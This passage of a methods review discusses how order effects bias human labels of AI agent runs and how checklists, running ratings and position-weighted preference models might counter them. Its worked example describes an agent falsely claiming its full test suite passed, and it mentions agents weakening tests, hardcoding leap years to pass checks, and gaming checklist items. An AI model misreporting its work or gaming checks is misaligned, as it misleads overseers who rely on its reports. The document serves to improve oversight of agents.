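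People who answered after every piece gave a final probability of guilt that averaged 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defense's did (p = 0.009). Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order had no significant effect on either measure for people who answered after each set. Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted recency for complex tasks like this one even when people answer only at the end.

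In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. Their judgments averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defense last, not a significant difference (p = 0.28). Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appears when people process the latest evidence step by step. However, the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency, so they don't rule out a moderate order effect.

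The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. In the step-by-step group, each answer was close to what Bayes' theorem implied from these estimates and the previous answer. Exact Bayesian updating would have produced no order effect if the order hadn't changed how strong participants judged each piece to be. So participants may have found the same piece stronger when it came later, or small errors may have built up over the eight answers.

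The other group showed no order effect, but that did not make it more accurate by this standard. When the defense's evidence came last, people who answered after each set put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own estimates implied 63%.

### Whether the wording explains the conflict

One hypothesis is that the two questions have opposite effects. A cumulative question makes people adjust their last answer for the newest evidence, which is how the belief-adjustment model produces recency. A momentary question has them rate each moment separately, without adjusting an earlier answer, and when they later give an overall rating, they lean toward the average of those ratings.

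Neither Ariely nor Qiao and Lagnado varied the question, so their results don't test this. The experiments also differed in many other ways. Ariely's participants rated pain that lasted for seconds, while those in the guilt experiment judged trial evidence made up of arguments for and against a claim. Ariely also collected a separate overall rating at the end, but in the guilt experiment the last running answer was the final judgment.

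The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the people who answered after each set of evidence also gave cumulative ratings, two instead of eight, and showed no significant order effect. The interval between ratings seems to matter as well. A team that needs cumulative ratings, for instance to decide when to stop a failing run, should probably ask for only a few.

The planted-defect test could settle the question for agent logs. One group of labelers would give momentary ratings and another would give cumulative ratings at the same points in the same runs, and both would answer the same overall question at the end. Suppose moving the defect from early to late raises the share of failure verdicts from 35% to 40% in the momentary group and from 30% to 50% in the cumulative group. Detecting the difference between those two increases with 80% power takes about 320 verdicts for each combination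 of rating type and defect position, or about 1,300 in total. Showing whether either rating type improves on ordinary labeling requires a third group with no running ratings, which would bring the total to about 1,900.

### Asking for an overall label or calculating one

Ariely's results support having labelers give momentary ratings before the overall label. About a third of the original gap between overall ratings of rising and falling pressure remained, though, because people still weighted the moments themselves.

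In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder had people continuously rate the quality of a three-minute video and also give overall ratings to stretches of 10 to 180 seconds. Their model calculates the overall ratings from the continuous ones by giving exponentially less weight to older moments. If labelers of agent runs do something similar, two runs with the same momentary ratings in a different order will get different overall labels. Averaging the momentary ratings removes this source of order effects, but it has the same weaknesses as averaging segment scores.

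A calculated label may also be higher or lower than a single rating given afterwards. Warsinke, Spang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study*, showed one-minute virtual-reality videos to 20 people. During four of the videos, a sound prompted each person to rate their emotions every ten seconds, and the researchers averaged these ratings. For four other videos, each person gave a single rating afterwards. The table shows how pleasant they felt, on a scale from 1 to 9.

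| Type of video | Average of running ratings | Single rating afterwards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant and exciting | 4.64 | 4.00 | 0.086 |
| Pleasant and exciting | 5.01 | 6.25 | 0.009 |
| Unpleasant and calm | 4.71 | 3.52 | 0.001 |
| Pleasant and calm | 5.63 | 6.80 | 0.030 |

The single ratings were further from the middle of the scale in all four groups, and the difference was significant in three. With a pass mark of 6, both kinds of pleasant video would pass on the single ratings, and neither would pass on the averaged running ratings. A team that switches from single ratings to averaged running ratings therefore has to set a new pass mark, and it shouldn't mix the two in one dataset without adjusting them.

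Warsinke and colleagues see the result as consistent with the peak-end rule, but they note that averaging can also pull ratings toward the middle on its own. They say they can't determine which method came closer to what people felt. The two methods also used different screens, a two-dimensional grid and a row of nine points. The screens are a somewhat less likely cause because ratings of how excited people felt, collected on the same two screens, showed no significant differences. The study didn't vary the order of events within a video, so it doesn't measure an order effect.

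### Running ratings of robots and other agents

The best-known use of such ratings in training agents is *reward sketching*. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues developed it for robot arms that lift and stack objects (*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, 2019). An annotator moves the cursor along a video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 that shows the robot's progress toward the goal. Annotators use the top of the scale only when the task is complete. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. A reward model trained on the sketches then assigns rewards to a much larger archive of recordings.

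A progress rating differs from both questions above. Like a cumulative rating, it depends on everything the robot has done, but it describes the current state of the task, so annotators can check it against what they see. If the green block is on the red one, the robot has succeeded, however clumsy it was earlier. Annotators can also move the video backwards and forwards, so they may know how the episode ends before they rate its beginning. Sketching therefore differs from Ariely's experiment, where people rated the pain as they felt it.

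Cabi and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings within each episode because they found that annotators agreed well on which moments in an episode were better but often used the scale differently. If the annotator's sketch is more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another, the model's reward has to be at least 0.1 higher there. Rankings within episodes can't show whether one run was better than another, so a second rule provides a common anchor. Moments that the annotator marked as successful should get a reward of at least 0.9, and the others at most 0.7. Many agent runs have no visible moment of success, so a team labeling them would need some other anchor.

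Progress curves also don't suit every task. Cabi and colleagues give the examples of walking, which repeats the same movements, and tasks where speed matters. Debugging may be another poor fit, since an agent can spend forty useful steps ruling out causes without getting visibly closer to a fix.

Later projects often asked people for less than a full curve. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports that sketching continuous curves for players in language games took raters a long time, and that the curves were hard to keep consistent between raters and tasks. The raters instead marked the moment of success with a single spike, or left the line flat if the player failed. In *FLORA* (2026), annotators list each action of a robot with its start time, end time and outcome (success, normal, suboptimal or failure). If an action is suboptimal or fails, they must also describe what went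 wrong. Software then converts the list into a label for every frame.

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured what such simplifications save. Twelve annotators labeled 100 robot recordings in four ways, and two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the protocol.

| What annotators recorded | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
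| Stretches of poor or failed work | 90% | 1.4 |
| Boundaries between subtasks | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and stretches of poor work | 90% | 1.5 |

Marking boundaries and poor work took about 40% less time than giving scores. A formula then calculates the progress curve. If a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it was inserting, progress falls to 6/9, because the earlier subtasks are still complete. Annotators never have to decide how much a late failure should reduce the credit for earlier work, a decision that recency could bias in a cumulative rating. But acceptance in this study means following the protocol, so the table doesn't show that the labels were more accurate or had smaller order effects.

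For agents that operate computers, *CUARewardBench* (2025) collects human labels on single steps as well as whole runs. Annotators judge whether each step helps the run succeed. They can't always tell before seeing how the run ends, so the ending may influence their labels for early steps. *OSReward* (2026) uses a protocol closer to ordinary labeling, in which annotators replay the run step by step, then choose one verdict and write down their reasons.

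These projects collected ratings to train or test reward models, not to measure order effects. The comparisons with and without momentary ratings come from studies of pain, noise and stock charts, and nobody has shown the same benefit for people judging agents.

### Lag, attention and drift

People can follow gradual changes on video quite closely. In *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality*, viewers moved a slider while watching a video. Comparing these ratings with ratings of very short fragments shown separately indicated that viewers tracked changes in quality almost instantaneously. People take longer to settle on their first rating. Ariely discarded the first four seconds of every trial because people needed a few seconds to move the cursor from the middle of the scale to the level they wanted. Four seconds is 10% of a 40-second trial and 40% of a 10-second one.

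The labeler's delay also means that reactions to the end of the video can be lost. If a labeler reacts two seconds late and the recording stops with the video, a crash in the final second won't show up in the ratings. Keeping the slider active for a few seconds after the video ends solves this.

Spontaneous reactions are harder to match to events, because they can come well after an event or in anticipation of it. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. The six researchers then tried to work out from the recordings which of three disguised events was worth most and which least, but only one of them did significantly better than chance.

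Asking for a rating at the end of each segment removes the problem of reaction time for logs, but labelers may still notice an error long after it happened and take points off a later segment instead. This doesn't matter much if the label is a plain mean of the segment scores, but it does if the reward model learns from each segment's score. A separate field could let labelers assign a problem to an earlier segment without changing their original score.

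Ratings take time and interrupt reading. If labelers rate a 150-step run every ten steps, they give 15 ratings. At ten seconds each, these add two and a half minutes, less than a tenth of the reading time at the LongRCA Bench annotators' pace. Asking for a rating after every step would add 25 minutes and might make labelers lose track of what the agent is doing.

Labelers' standards can also change within a run. If someone gets stricter by 0.05 points with each segment, the mean falls by 0.1 points over five segments and by almost 0.5 over twenty, so long runs look worse than short ones of the same quality. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rating clips of robots could extend the scale downwards by giving a −1 to a clip that was worse than one that already had the lowest rating. This preserves the order of the clips, but labelers' mean ratings are comparable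 only if they all end up with the same scale.

Finally, labelers may feel committed to their early scores. Someone who has answered "8 so far" three times may hesitate to drop to a 3, which would produce primacy instead of the recency that the belief-adjustment model predicts. Momentary ratings reduce this hesitation, because a 3 for the current part doesn't contradict an 8 for an earlier one, but carryover can still keep the scores close together. Hiding earlier answers may help, and a team can test this by hiding them from half of its labelers and comparing how far each group's scores drop after a planted defect.

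## Using checklists, event records and labeler training

Running ratings collect labelers' impressions of quality more often, but with a checklist they instead look for particular events, such as a test run or a deleted file, and record the step at which each one happened. A formula that the developers fixed beforehand turns the checklist answers into the overall label.

### How a checklist limits order effects

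A labeler checking whether the agent tested its work can search the log for test commands instead of trying to remember something that happened at step 5, three hours earlier. Having to cite the step also makes it harder to answer from a general impression. A labeler who feels that the agent was careful has to point to a step where it took care, and a colleague can quickly check that step.

Fixed weights also remove the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model, because deleting a file lowers the score by the same number of points at step 5 as at step 145.

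Order can still affect the label if labelers miss early events more often than late ones. If an error costs $w$ points and labelers notice it with probability $p_k$ when it occurs at position $k$, then

$$\text{average penalty}=p_k\,w$$

Suppose a scoring formula deducts 10 points for each error labelers notice, and they notice 60% of errors made early in a run and 90% of those made late. The average penalty is then 6 points for an early error and 9 for a late one, so late errors count 50% more even though the formula gives both the same weight.

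Order effects are easier to fix when labelers miss events than when they notice events but weigh them unevenly. Developers can plant defects at different positions in the logs and measure how often labelers catch them at each position. If labelers catch few of the early defects, developers can have a second person read only the first half of each log, or use software to list every file deletion.

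### Scoring one coding run

Suppose an agent has to fix an invoice program that calculates the wrong due dates in leap years. The developers write six questions worth 100 points in total, and a labeler uses them to score a 60-step run.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Answer and evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the final code pass the developers' own tests? | 40 | Yes (software check) | 40 |
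| Did the agent reproduce the bug before editing any code? | 10 | Yes (step 4) | 10 |
| Did it repair every error it introduced? | 10 | Yes (broke time zones at step 12, fixed them at step 27) | 10 |
| Did it run the full test suite after its last edit? | 15 | No (last edit at step 44, then only one test file at step 46) | 0 |
| Did it remove its temporary files? | 10 | No (a debugging file from step 38 remains) | 0 |
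| Is its final message accurate? | 15 | No (step 60 claims that the full suite passed) | 0 |

The run gets 60 points. A labeler giving an overall impression might have scored it higher, because the code works and the run ends with a confident summary. With the checklist, the labeler has to check the summary's claim against step 46. The run loses 10 points for the debugging file whether the agent created it at step 3 or step 38. A separate veto, like the one for segment scores, would set the label to zero if the agent had weakened a test or opened private credentials.

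The agent loses 15 points for skipping the full test suite and another 15 for making a false claim about it. If it had admitted to running only one file, it would have scored 75. Separate penalties are reasonable if the developers want to reward honest reports, but accidental overlap between questions is a problem. For example, a checklist that included both "Did the agent test its work?" and "Did it verify the fix?" would penalize one omission twice.

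A "no" on the checklist is harder to document than a "yes", because labelers can't cite a step where something didn't happen. They can instead cite the steps they searched, such as 44 to 60. The questions also need careful wording, because one like "Was the agent careful?" would bring back the overall impression that the checklist is supposed to replace.

It's safer for developers to set the weights by discussing what they want than by using regression on old overall labels to estimate how much each item mattered to people. If those labelers overweighted endings, the regression would give too many points to items that usually come late, such as the final message.

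### What annotators of agent runs record

Some researchers already collect checklist-like labels, though to find errors rather than to counter order effects. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging annotated 148 runs by agents that answered research questions or fixed code. They went through every model call and tool call in order and recorded each error's location, category, evidence, description and impact (low, medium or high). After logging the errors, they rated the whole run on how well the agent followed instructions, how good its plan was, and how secure and reliable its work was.

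The annotators still made those final ratings by judgment, so they could give too much weight to the ending even with their own notes in front of them. An unweighted count of errors wouldn't be a good substitute. Of the 841 errors, 353 were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, so the count would depend heavily on them. Failures of outside services were rare, so they would add little to the count even though they could stop a run completely.

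Reviewers checked 63 of the runs and changed 62 of the 1,141 annotated calls, or 5.4%. Deshpande and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels, and it is easier to accept a label than to choose the same one independently. Only 29% of all calls in the dataset contained an error, so the reviewers probably had nothing to dispute in most of the calls they left unchanged.

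Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, use a much smaller unit. They cut an agent's run off at a point where it could do something risky, and have a model write the next thought and action. Annotators then apply one of three written scales:

- how far the thought recognizes the risk, from not at all to spelling out a future consequence,
- what type of action the agent takes, such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing,
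- whether the action is safe.

Three people labeled each of 243 samples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance agreement), was 0.74 overall. It was 0.76 for safety and 0.73 for the type of action, but only 0.51 for recognizing the risk. The comparison is rough because each scale had its own sample of about 80 items, but it suggests that checklist items should describe what an agent did rather than how well it understood the situation. Because the record stops at the decision, no later outcome can influence these labels. The protocol doesn't produce an overall label for a run.

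*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for labeling logs step by step with questions that the user writes. A question can depend on an earlier answer, so that annotators explain what went wrong only if they have marked a step as critical. The paper gives an example of why the overall result isn't enough. In one run, the agents answered a trivia question correctly, but they spent eight search cycles on irrelevant celebrities, and one agent confirmed that a man was an actor although its own reasoning described him as a software engineer.

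The agreement figure for this tool comes from two language models, which gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions (a kappa of 0.82). Huang and colleagues don't report agreement between people.

As with any measure of agreement, none of these figures rules out an order effect that all the annotators share.

### Marking events for the labeler

Software can also find the events and point them out. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) does this for people who compare pairs of short videos of a robot arm moving cans. Buttons take the labeler to collisions and to the moments when the robot picks up or releases a can. Charts show unusual features of each video, such as a long path or a high contact force. The system also starts with varied pairs, so that labelers see the range of behavior early, and gives them feedback on their consistency.

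The interviews that led to this design show how criteria can shift during a session. One participant first thought knocking a can over was a serious fault because the robot wouldn't be able to grab it, but he changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. In a labeling project, he would have applied one standard to the early videos and another to the later ones. Written items with fixed weights prevent that particular shift.

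Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 42 people, half of whom used an ordinary interface with the two videos side by side. Each person compared 105 different pairs plus 10 repeats, and wasn't told that any pairs were repeated.

| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
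| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

Consistency improved significantly (p = 0.0046), and labeling took 39% longer. The differences in confidence and effort weren't significant.

However, labels can be consistent without being accurate. A labeler who always chose the robot with the better ending would be perfectly consistent. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels. They also tested all the features together, so the gain may not come from the marked events. The system praised people for repeating a choice and suggested a break when they didn't, which could by itself have made them try to remember their earlier answers.

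The test shows that labelers are poor judges of what they have missed. In interviews, eight of the 21 people with the ordinary interface had overlooked the orientation of the object or gripper, which was visible in the videos, and 14 had overlooked contact force, which the videos didn't show. Yet both groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they might have missed important details (4.00 and 3.90 out of 7). Asking labelers whether they read the whole log carefully is therefore a weak check.

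### A checklist that made people more confident when they were wrong

The closest test on long agent logs had less encouraging results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. In an initial study with 12 people, one task was to calculate the savings from annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only half of those participants noticed.

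The researchers then compared three ways of summarizing a finished run, again with 12 people. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, paired with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
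| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowcharts encourage this reasoning because people can miss a badly executed step when the plan looks sensible.

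For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the checklist. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced which version came first and which tasks went with each version.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
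| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The 4-point gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each version, so the checklist didn't help them catch more errors. The gain came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. People recognized wrong answers faster with the checklist, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

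More worryingly, when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the checklist than without it (standardized effect 0.85, 95% interval 0.01 to 1.88). In a labeling project that gives confident labels more weight, this would give those mistakes more influence.

The way the researchers filled in the checklist probably contributed, because they based the marks on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that requirement got a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have raised confidence. The result doesn't directly apply to the coding checklist above, where labelers start with blank boxes and have to look for the evidence, but it is a strong reason not to fill in the boxes for them.

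The participants could also browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the versions. Neither this study nor the robot study varied when errors occurred, so neither provides evidence about order effects.

### Keeping a diary of events

A supervisor who writes an annual appraisal in December remembers November better than February, and labelers have a similar problem with long episodes. A familiar remedy is to keep a diary of good and bad incidents during the year. Labelers can likewise write down notable events and their step numbers as they read, then review the notes before giving the overall label. A diary doesn't need a list of questions in advance, so it can capture events nobody foresaw.

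A diary's weakness is that labelers choose what to write down. A decisive error can look like an ordinary command when it happens, as in the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, so a diary written strictly in order may record the error's effects but omit the error itself. Labelers need to be able to add entries for earlier steps once they understand what happened.

A tired reader may also write less towards the end, which would give the beginning more weight. The planted-defect test can reveal this if developers count how often readers record the defect at each position.

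Consulting a diary makes early events easier to recall, but it doesn't settle how much they should count. Labelers can classify each entry as low, medium or high impact, as in TRAIL, and subtract points accordingly, for example 1, 3 or 10. Ideally, people who haven't yet seen how the run ended should rate the impact, although they may underrate mistakes that only turn out to be harmful later.

### Training and instructions alone

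Evidence suggests that explaining the task to labelers isn't enough to prevent order effects, so the easiest remedy, telling them to consider the whole run equally, may not work. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, the recency effect survived training designed to help participants understand the task as fully as possible and assess each piece of evidence better. In the belief-adjustment model, the order effect arises when people combine new evidence with what they already believe, and they can understand each piece of evidence without knowing how to combine it.

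The same experiments also complicate that model's prediction that order shouldn't matter when all the evidence points one way. When each person judged several sets of evidence, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in value, whether or not the items conflicted. Labelers might therefore show an order effect even on a run that is good throughout, if some parts are much better than others.

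Teaching a specific rule for combining evidence is more promising. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge pairs of paths in a delivery game by partial return, the sum of the rewards along each path. This is close to the training one would want for countering order effects, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of the rewards. Participants learned to calculate the sum, saw a worked example, practiced with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. Another group learned to use regret (the reward a path wastes), and a control group learned neither.

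Both kinds of training brought choices significantly closer to the intended rule (p < 0.01). The result is probably less certain than that p-value implies, because the tests compared individual labels and only ten people produced the roughly 500 labels in each group.

In a further experiment, the training for partial return carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, but the training for regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained people's choices also fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return, so training hadn't taught people to add up rewards reliably.

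Changing the question had smaller effects. The researchers gave groups of nine people one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with chance events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected result, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret instead. New wording needs a pilot test because people may not interpret it as intended.

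Labels that fit a rule better don't necessarily lead to a better reward model, either. In the original game, training people to use partial return made their choices fit that rule, but the rewards learned from those choices were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the true rewards from partial-return choices. Training people towards regret improved the learned rewards.

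These experiments measured how well people's choices fit a formula, not whether those choices changed when the same events came in a different order. Participants also knew the exact rewards, whereas someone labeling a coding run has no agreed number for each step. A checklist provides those numbers, so training labelers to use one may work better than asking them to be even-handed.

### Missing items and spillover

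Anything a checklist leaves out has no effect on the score. In the invoice example, suppose the agent had fixed the program by typing in every leap year up to 2032. If the developers' tests only covered those years, the code would pass and the run could score 100, although the program would fail in 2036. An agent trained on such labels could also learn to satisfy the six items and neglect everything else.

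One precaution is to add an open question asking labelers what else mattered and at which step. Developers can use the answers to revise the checklist between rounds of labeling. Changing it during a round would hold runs labeled early and late to different standards.

Writing a good list also takes a fairly large sample of runs. In *Annotrace*, a language model can propose questions after reading ten random runs. If a type of failure occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that none of those ten contains it. Developers should add rare but serious failures themselves, even if none has appeared yet.

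Vague checklist items can also lead labelers to disagree. In the coding runs that TRAIL reviewers checked, a third of their changes concerned "resource abuse", the category for needlessly repeated tool calls. Labelers would probably agree more easily on a definition such as three identical calls in a row.

Answers can also influence each other, much like carryover between segments. A labeler who has just recorded that the code fails its tests may read an ambiguous final message as dishonest. If the question about the result comes first on every form, all labelers may share this bias. The problem can be avoided if software checks the result and the form hides it until the labeler has answered the other questions, although labelers can often see the result in the log anyway. Shang and colleagues limit this influence by using only the agent's thought to judge whether it recognized a risk, and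 its action to judge safety, so a thoughtful explanation can't make a harmful action look safer.

A more thorough solution is to have each labeler answer one question for many runs before moving on to the next question. This works well for questions that a text search can answer, such as whether the agent ran the full test suite. It would take a lot of time for questions that require reading the whole log.

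### Drafts written by a language model

A language model can fill in a checklist in seconds, and people can then correct its answers, as they do in the tool *Annotrace*. The tool records whether each answer came from the model or a person, and the model's suggestions never replace a person's answer. But people may still accept a plausible suggestion instead of searching the log, an effect called *anchoring*.

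Anchoring on a model's draft matters because the model can have its own order effect, and labelers who accept its drafts will all share that effect. Liang and colleagues, for example, observed that automated auditors placed errors too late in the episode.

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had a language model and human reviewers separately label 225 runs by agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, such as reading sensor data and creating work orders. The reviewers couldn't see the model's labels. Both looked for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that didn't fit the evidence, the task or the agent's role. The model found hallucinations in 79.1% of the runs and the humans in 68.3%, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.456.

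The reported figures imply that the model and the reviewers disagreed on 48 runs, about a fifth of the dataset. The model flagged 36 runs that the reviewers passed and passed 12 that the reviewers flagged. If the reviewers had accepted the model's answers, all 48 labels would have been different. Badave and colleagues didn't have a second group of reviewers who saw the drafts, so their results don't show how many labels anchoring would have changed. The results also don't show that the reviewers were right each time.

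Developers can still use a model's help by showing its draft only after the labeler has answered every question. The labeler then reviews each disagreement and decides whether to change the answer. If developers keep the answers from before and after this review, they can measure how often the draft changed people's minds and whether those changes were mostly about early or late events.

This could also reduce the differences in detection that remain when labelers use a checklist. Suppose labelers notice 60% of early errors and 90% of late ones, while the model finds 70% of both. If labelers and the model miss errors independently, and labelers accept every correct suggestion, together they find 88% of early errors and 97% of late ones. A late error would then count about 10% more than an early one, instead of 50% more. The improvement would be smaller if labelers and the model tended to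 miss the same errors, which is likely for mistakes that look like ordinary commands when they happen.

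## Putting position weights into the preference model

A team that already has thousands of overall labels may not be able to afford new ones, but it can still change the formula that links those labels to rewards. The usual Bradley-Terry model compares partial returns, so it counts every part of a run equally. Multiplying each segment's reward by a *position weight* lets the formula describe a labeler who doesn't:

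$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_k w_k\, r^A_k\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_k w_k\, r^A_k\right)+\exp\left(\sum_k w_k\, r^B_k\right)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for the $k$-th segment and $w_k$ is how much weight labelers give to whichever segment comes $k$-th. Developers estimate both from the overall labels, then discard the weights and train the agent on the rewards alone. If the fit works, the weights capture the order effect and keep it out of the rewards. The pilot regression described earlier also estimates position weights, but it needs people to score the segments instead of the reward model.

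### Three shapes for the weights

Each shape in the table starts from a simple expression. Developers then rescale the weights to average 1, which makes equal weighting a special case. In the second row, $z_k$ is the segment's position on a scale from −1 (first) to 1 (last).

| Shape | Expression before rescaling | Numbers to estimate | Example with four segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential recency | $\gamma^{\,n-k}$ | 1 | 0.27, 0.53, 1.07, 2.13 ($\gamma=0.5$) |
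| Curve high at both ends | $1+a z_k+b z_k^2$ | 2 | 1.29, 0.71, 0.71, 1.29 ($a=0$, $b=1$) |
| Free weights | $e^{u_k}$ | $n-1$ | any positive weights |

Exponential recency needs the least data, but its weights can only rise or fall steadily, so no value of $\gamma$ makes both ends count more than the middle. A $\gamma$ above 1 turns it into primacy. In the curve, $a$ tilts the weights toward the end and $b$ raises both ends together. Free weights can take any shape, including a spike at position 3 caused by noise. For a 150-step run, it makes sense to estimate one weight for each fifth or tenth, because 149 separate weights would need far more labels than most teams have.

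Rescaling is necessary because doubling every weight and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### A labeler who picks the worse run

Suppose two runs have four segments each, with rewards A = (4, 4, 1, 1) and B = (1, 1, 3, 3). A's return is 10 and B's is 8. The labeler's weights are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which follow the curve from the table with $a=0.6$ and $b=0$.

| | A | B | Probability of choosing B |
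|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 0.12 |
| Labeler's weights | 1.6 + 3.2 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 7.6 | 0.4 + 0.8 + 3.6 + 4.8 = 9.6 | 0.88 |

An ordinary reward model trained on this labeler's choices learns the wrong values for the segments. Suppose the segments worth 4 contain careful testing, those worth 3 contain useful edits, and those worth 1 contain repeated searches. To predict that the labeler chooses B 88% of the time, B's total must be 2 higher than A's under the unweighted formula. Both runs include two segments of searches, which cancel out, so the model has to rate each segment of edits 1 point above each segment of testing, even though testing is actually worth 1 point more.

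### Fitting the weights, then dropping them

1. Divide the runs into segments by relative position, such as quarters.
2. Set up a reward model that scores each segment from its content. Don't give it the step number, the elapsed time or anything else that reveals the position.
3. Choose a shape for the weights and fit the weights and the reward model together, by maximizing the probability of the labels.
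4. Compare the fit with an equal-weight model on labels that neither has seen. If the weights don't improve the predictions, use equal weights.
5. Discard the weights and train the agent on the unweighted rewards.

The single comparison of A and B can't determine the weights. Two more comparisons, with the same kinds of work in other positions, are enough to determine the combined weight of each half. In the table, T stands for testing, E for edits and S for searches. In this formula, the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal the difference between the weighted sums.

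| First run | Second run | Labelers choose the first run | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, S, S | S, S, E, E | 12% | −2 |
| S, S, T, T | E, E, S, S | 99.8% | 6 |
| S, S, T, T | T, T, S, S | 99.2% | 4.8 |

Let $t$ and $e$ be how much more testing and edits are worth than searches. Let $W_1$ be the combined weight of the first two positions and $W_2$ that of the last two, so that $W_1+W_2=4$. The three rows then give

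$$W_1t-W_2e=-2,\qquad W_2t-W_1e=6,\qquad (W_2-W_1)\,t=4.8$$

Adding the first two equations gives $4(t-e)=4$, so testing is worth 1 more than edits whatever the weights are. Subtracting the first from the second gives $(W_2-W_1)(t+e)=8$. Combining this with the third equation gives $t=3$, $e=2$, $W_1=1.2$ and $W_2=2.8$, the values that produced the labels. Without the weights, A's total is higher than B's by $2t-2e=2$, which puts the runs back in the right order.

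An unweighted model given equal numbers of the first two comparisons would also put testing ahead, but only by about 0.12 points, whereas the weighted model recovers the full point. The two comparisons contain the same amounts of each kind of work in opposite positions, so the order effect partly cancels, as it does with counterbalancing.

These numbers come from labelers who follow the formula exactly. Real choices are noisier, and it takes many hundreds of labels to tell 99.8% from 99.2%. A team can check its own data beforehand by inventing rewards and weights for its actual runs, simulating labels from them, and testing whether the fit recovers the invented values.

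### When labels can't separate weights from rewards

The method works in the example because testing and edits each appear both early and late. If a kind of work always comes in the same position, a low weight on that position has the same effect as a low reward for that work.

Web search researchers have studied the same problem, because people click a result partly for its relevance and partly because it is near the top. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) covers models that multiply an item's relevance by the effect of its position. Its condition uses a graph with a dot for each position and a link between two dots if the same item has appeared in both places. If the links connect all the dots, clicks determine relevance up to a common scale, because an item seen in two positions gives the ratio of their effects. If the dots fall into separate groups, another model with different relevance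 always gives the same click probabilities.

Each preference label only compares two weighted sums, so it is less informative than a click, and connected positions are a minimum requirement. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons between clips don't uniquely determine the reward of each step even without position weights. In that paper, labelers also mark the reasons for each choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the choices and the reasons.

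Agent runs can easily fail the requirement, because setup work such as installing packages and reading the instructions usually comes first. If setup always fills the first segment and never appears later, the two models below make identical predictions for every possible pair of runs.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position weights | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20, 1.60 | 0.80, 0.71, 1.07, 1.42 |
| Good or poor setup | 4 or 1 | 2 or 0.5 |
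| Good or poor later segment | 3 or 1 | 3.38 or 1.13 |
| Run C, weighted | 10.8 | 10.8 |
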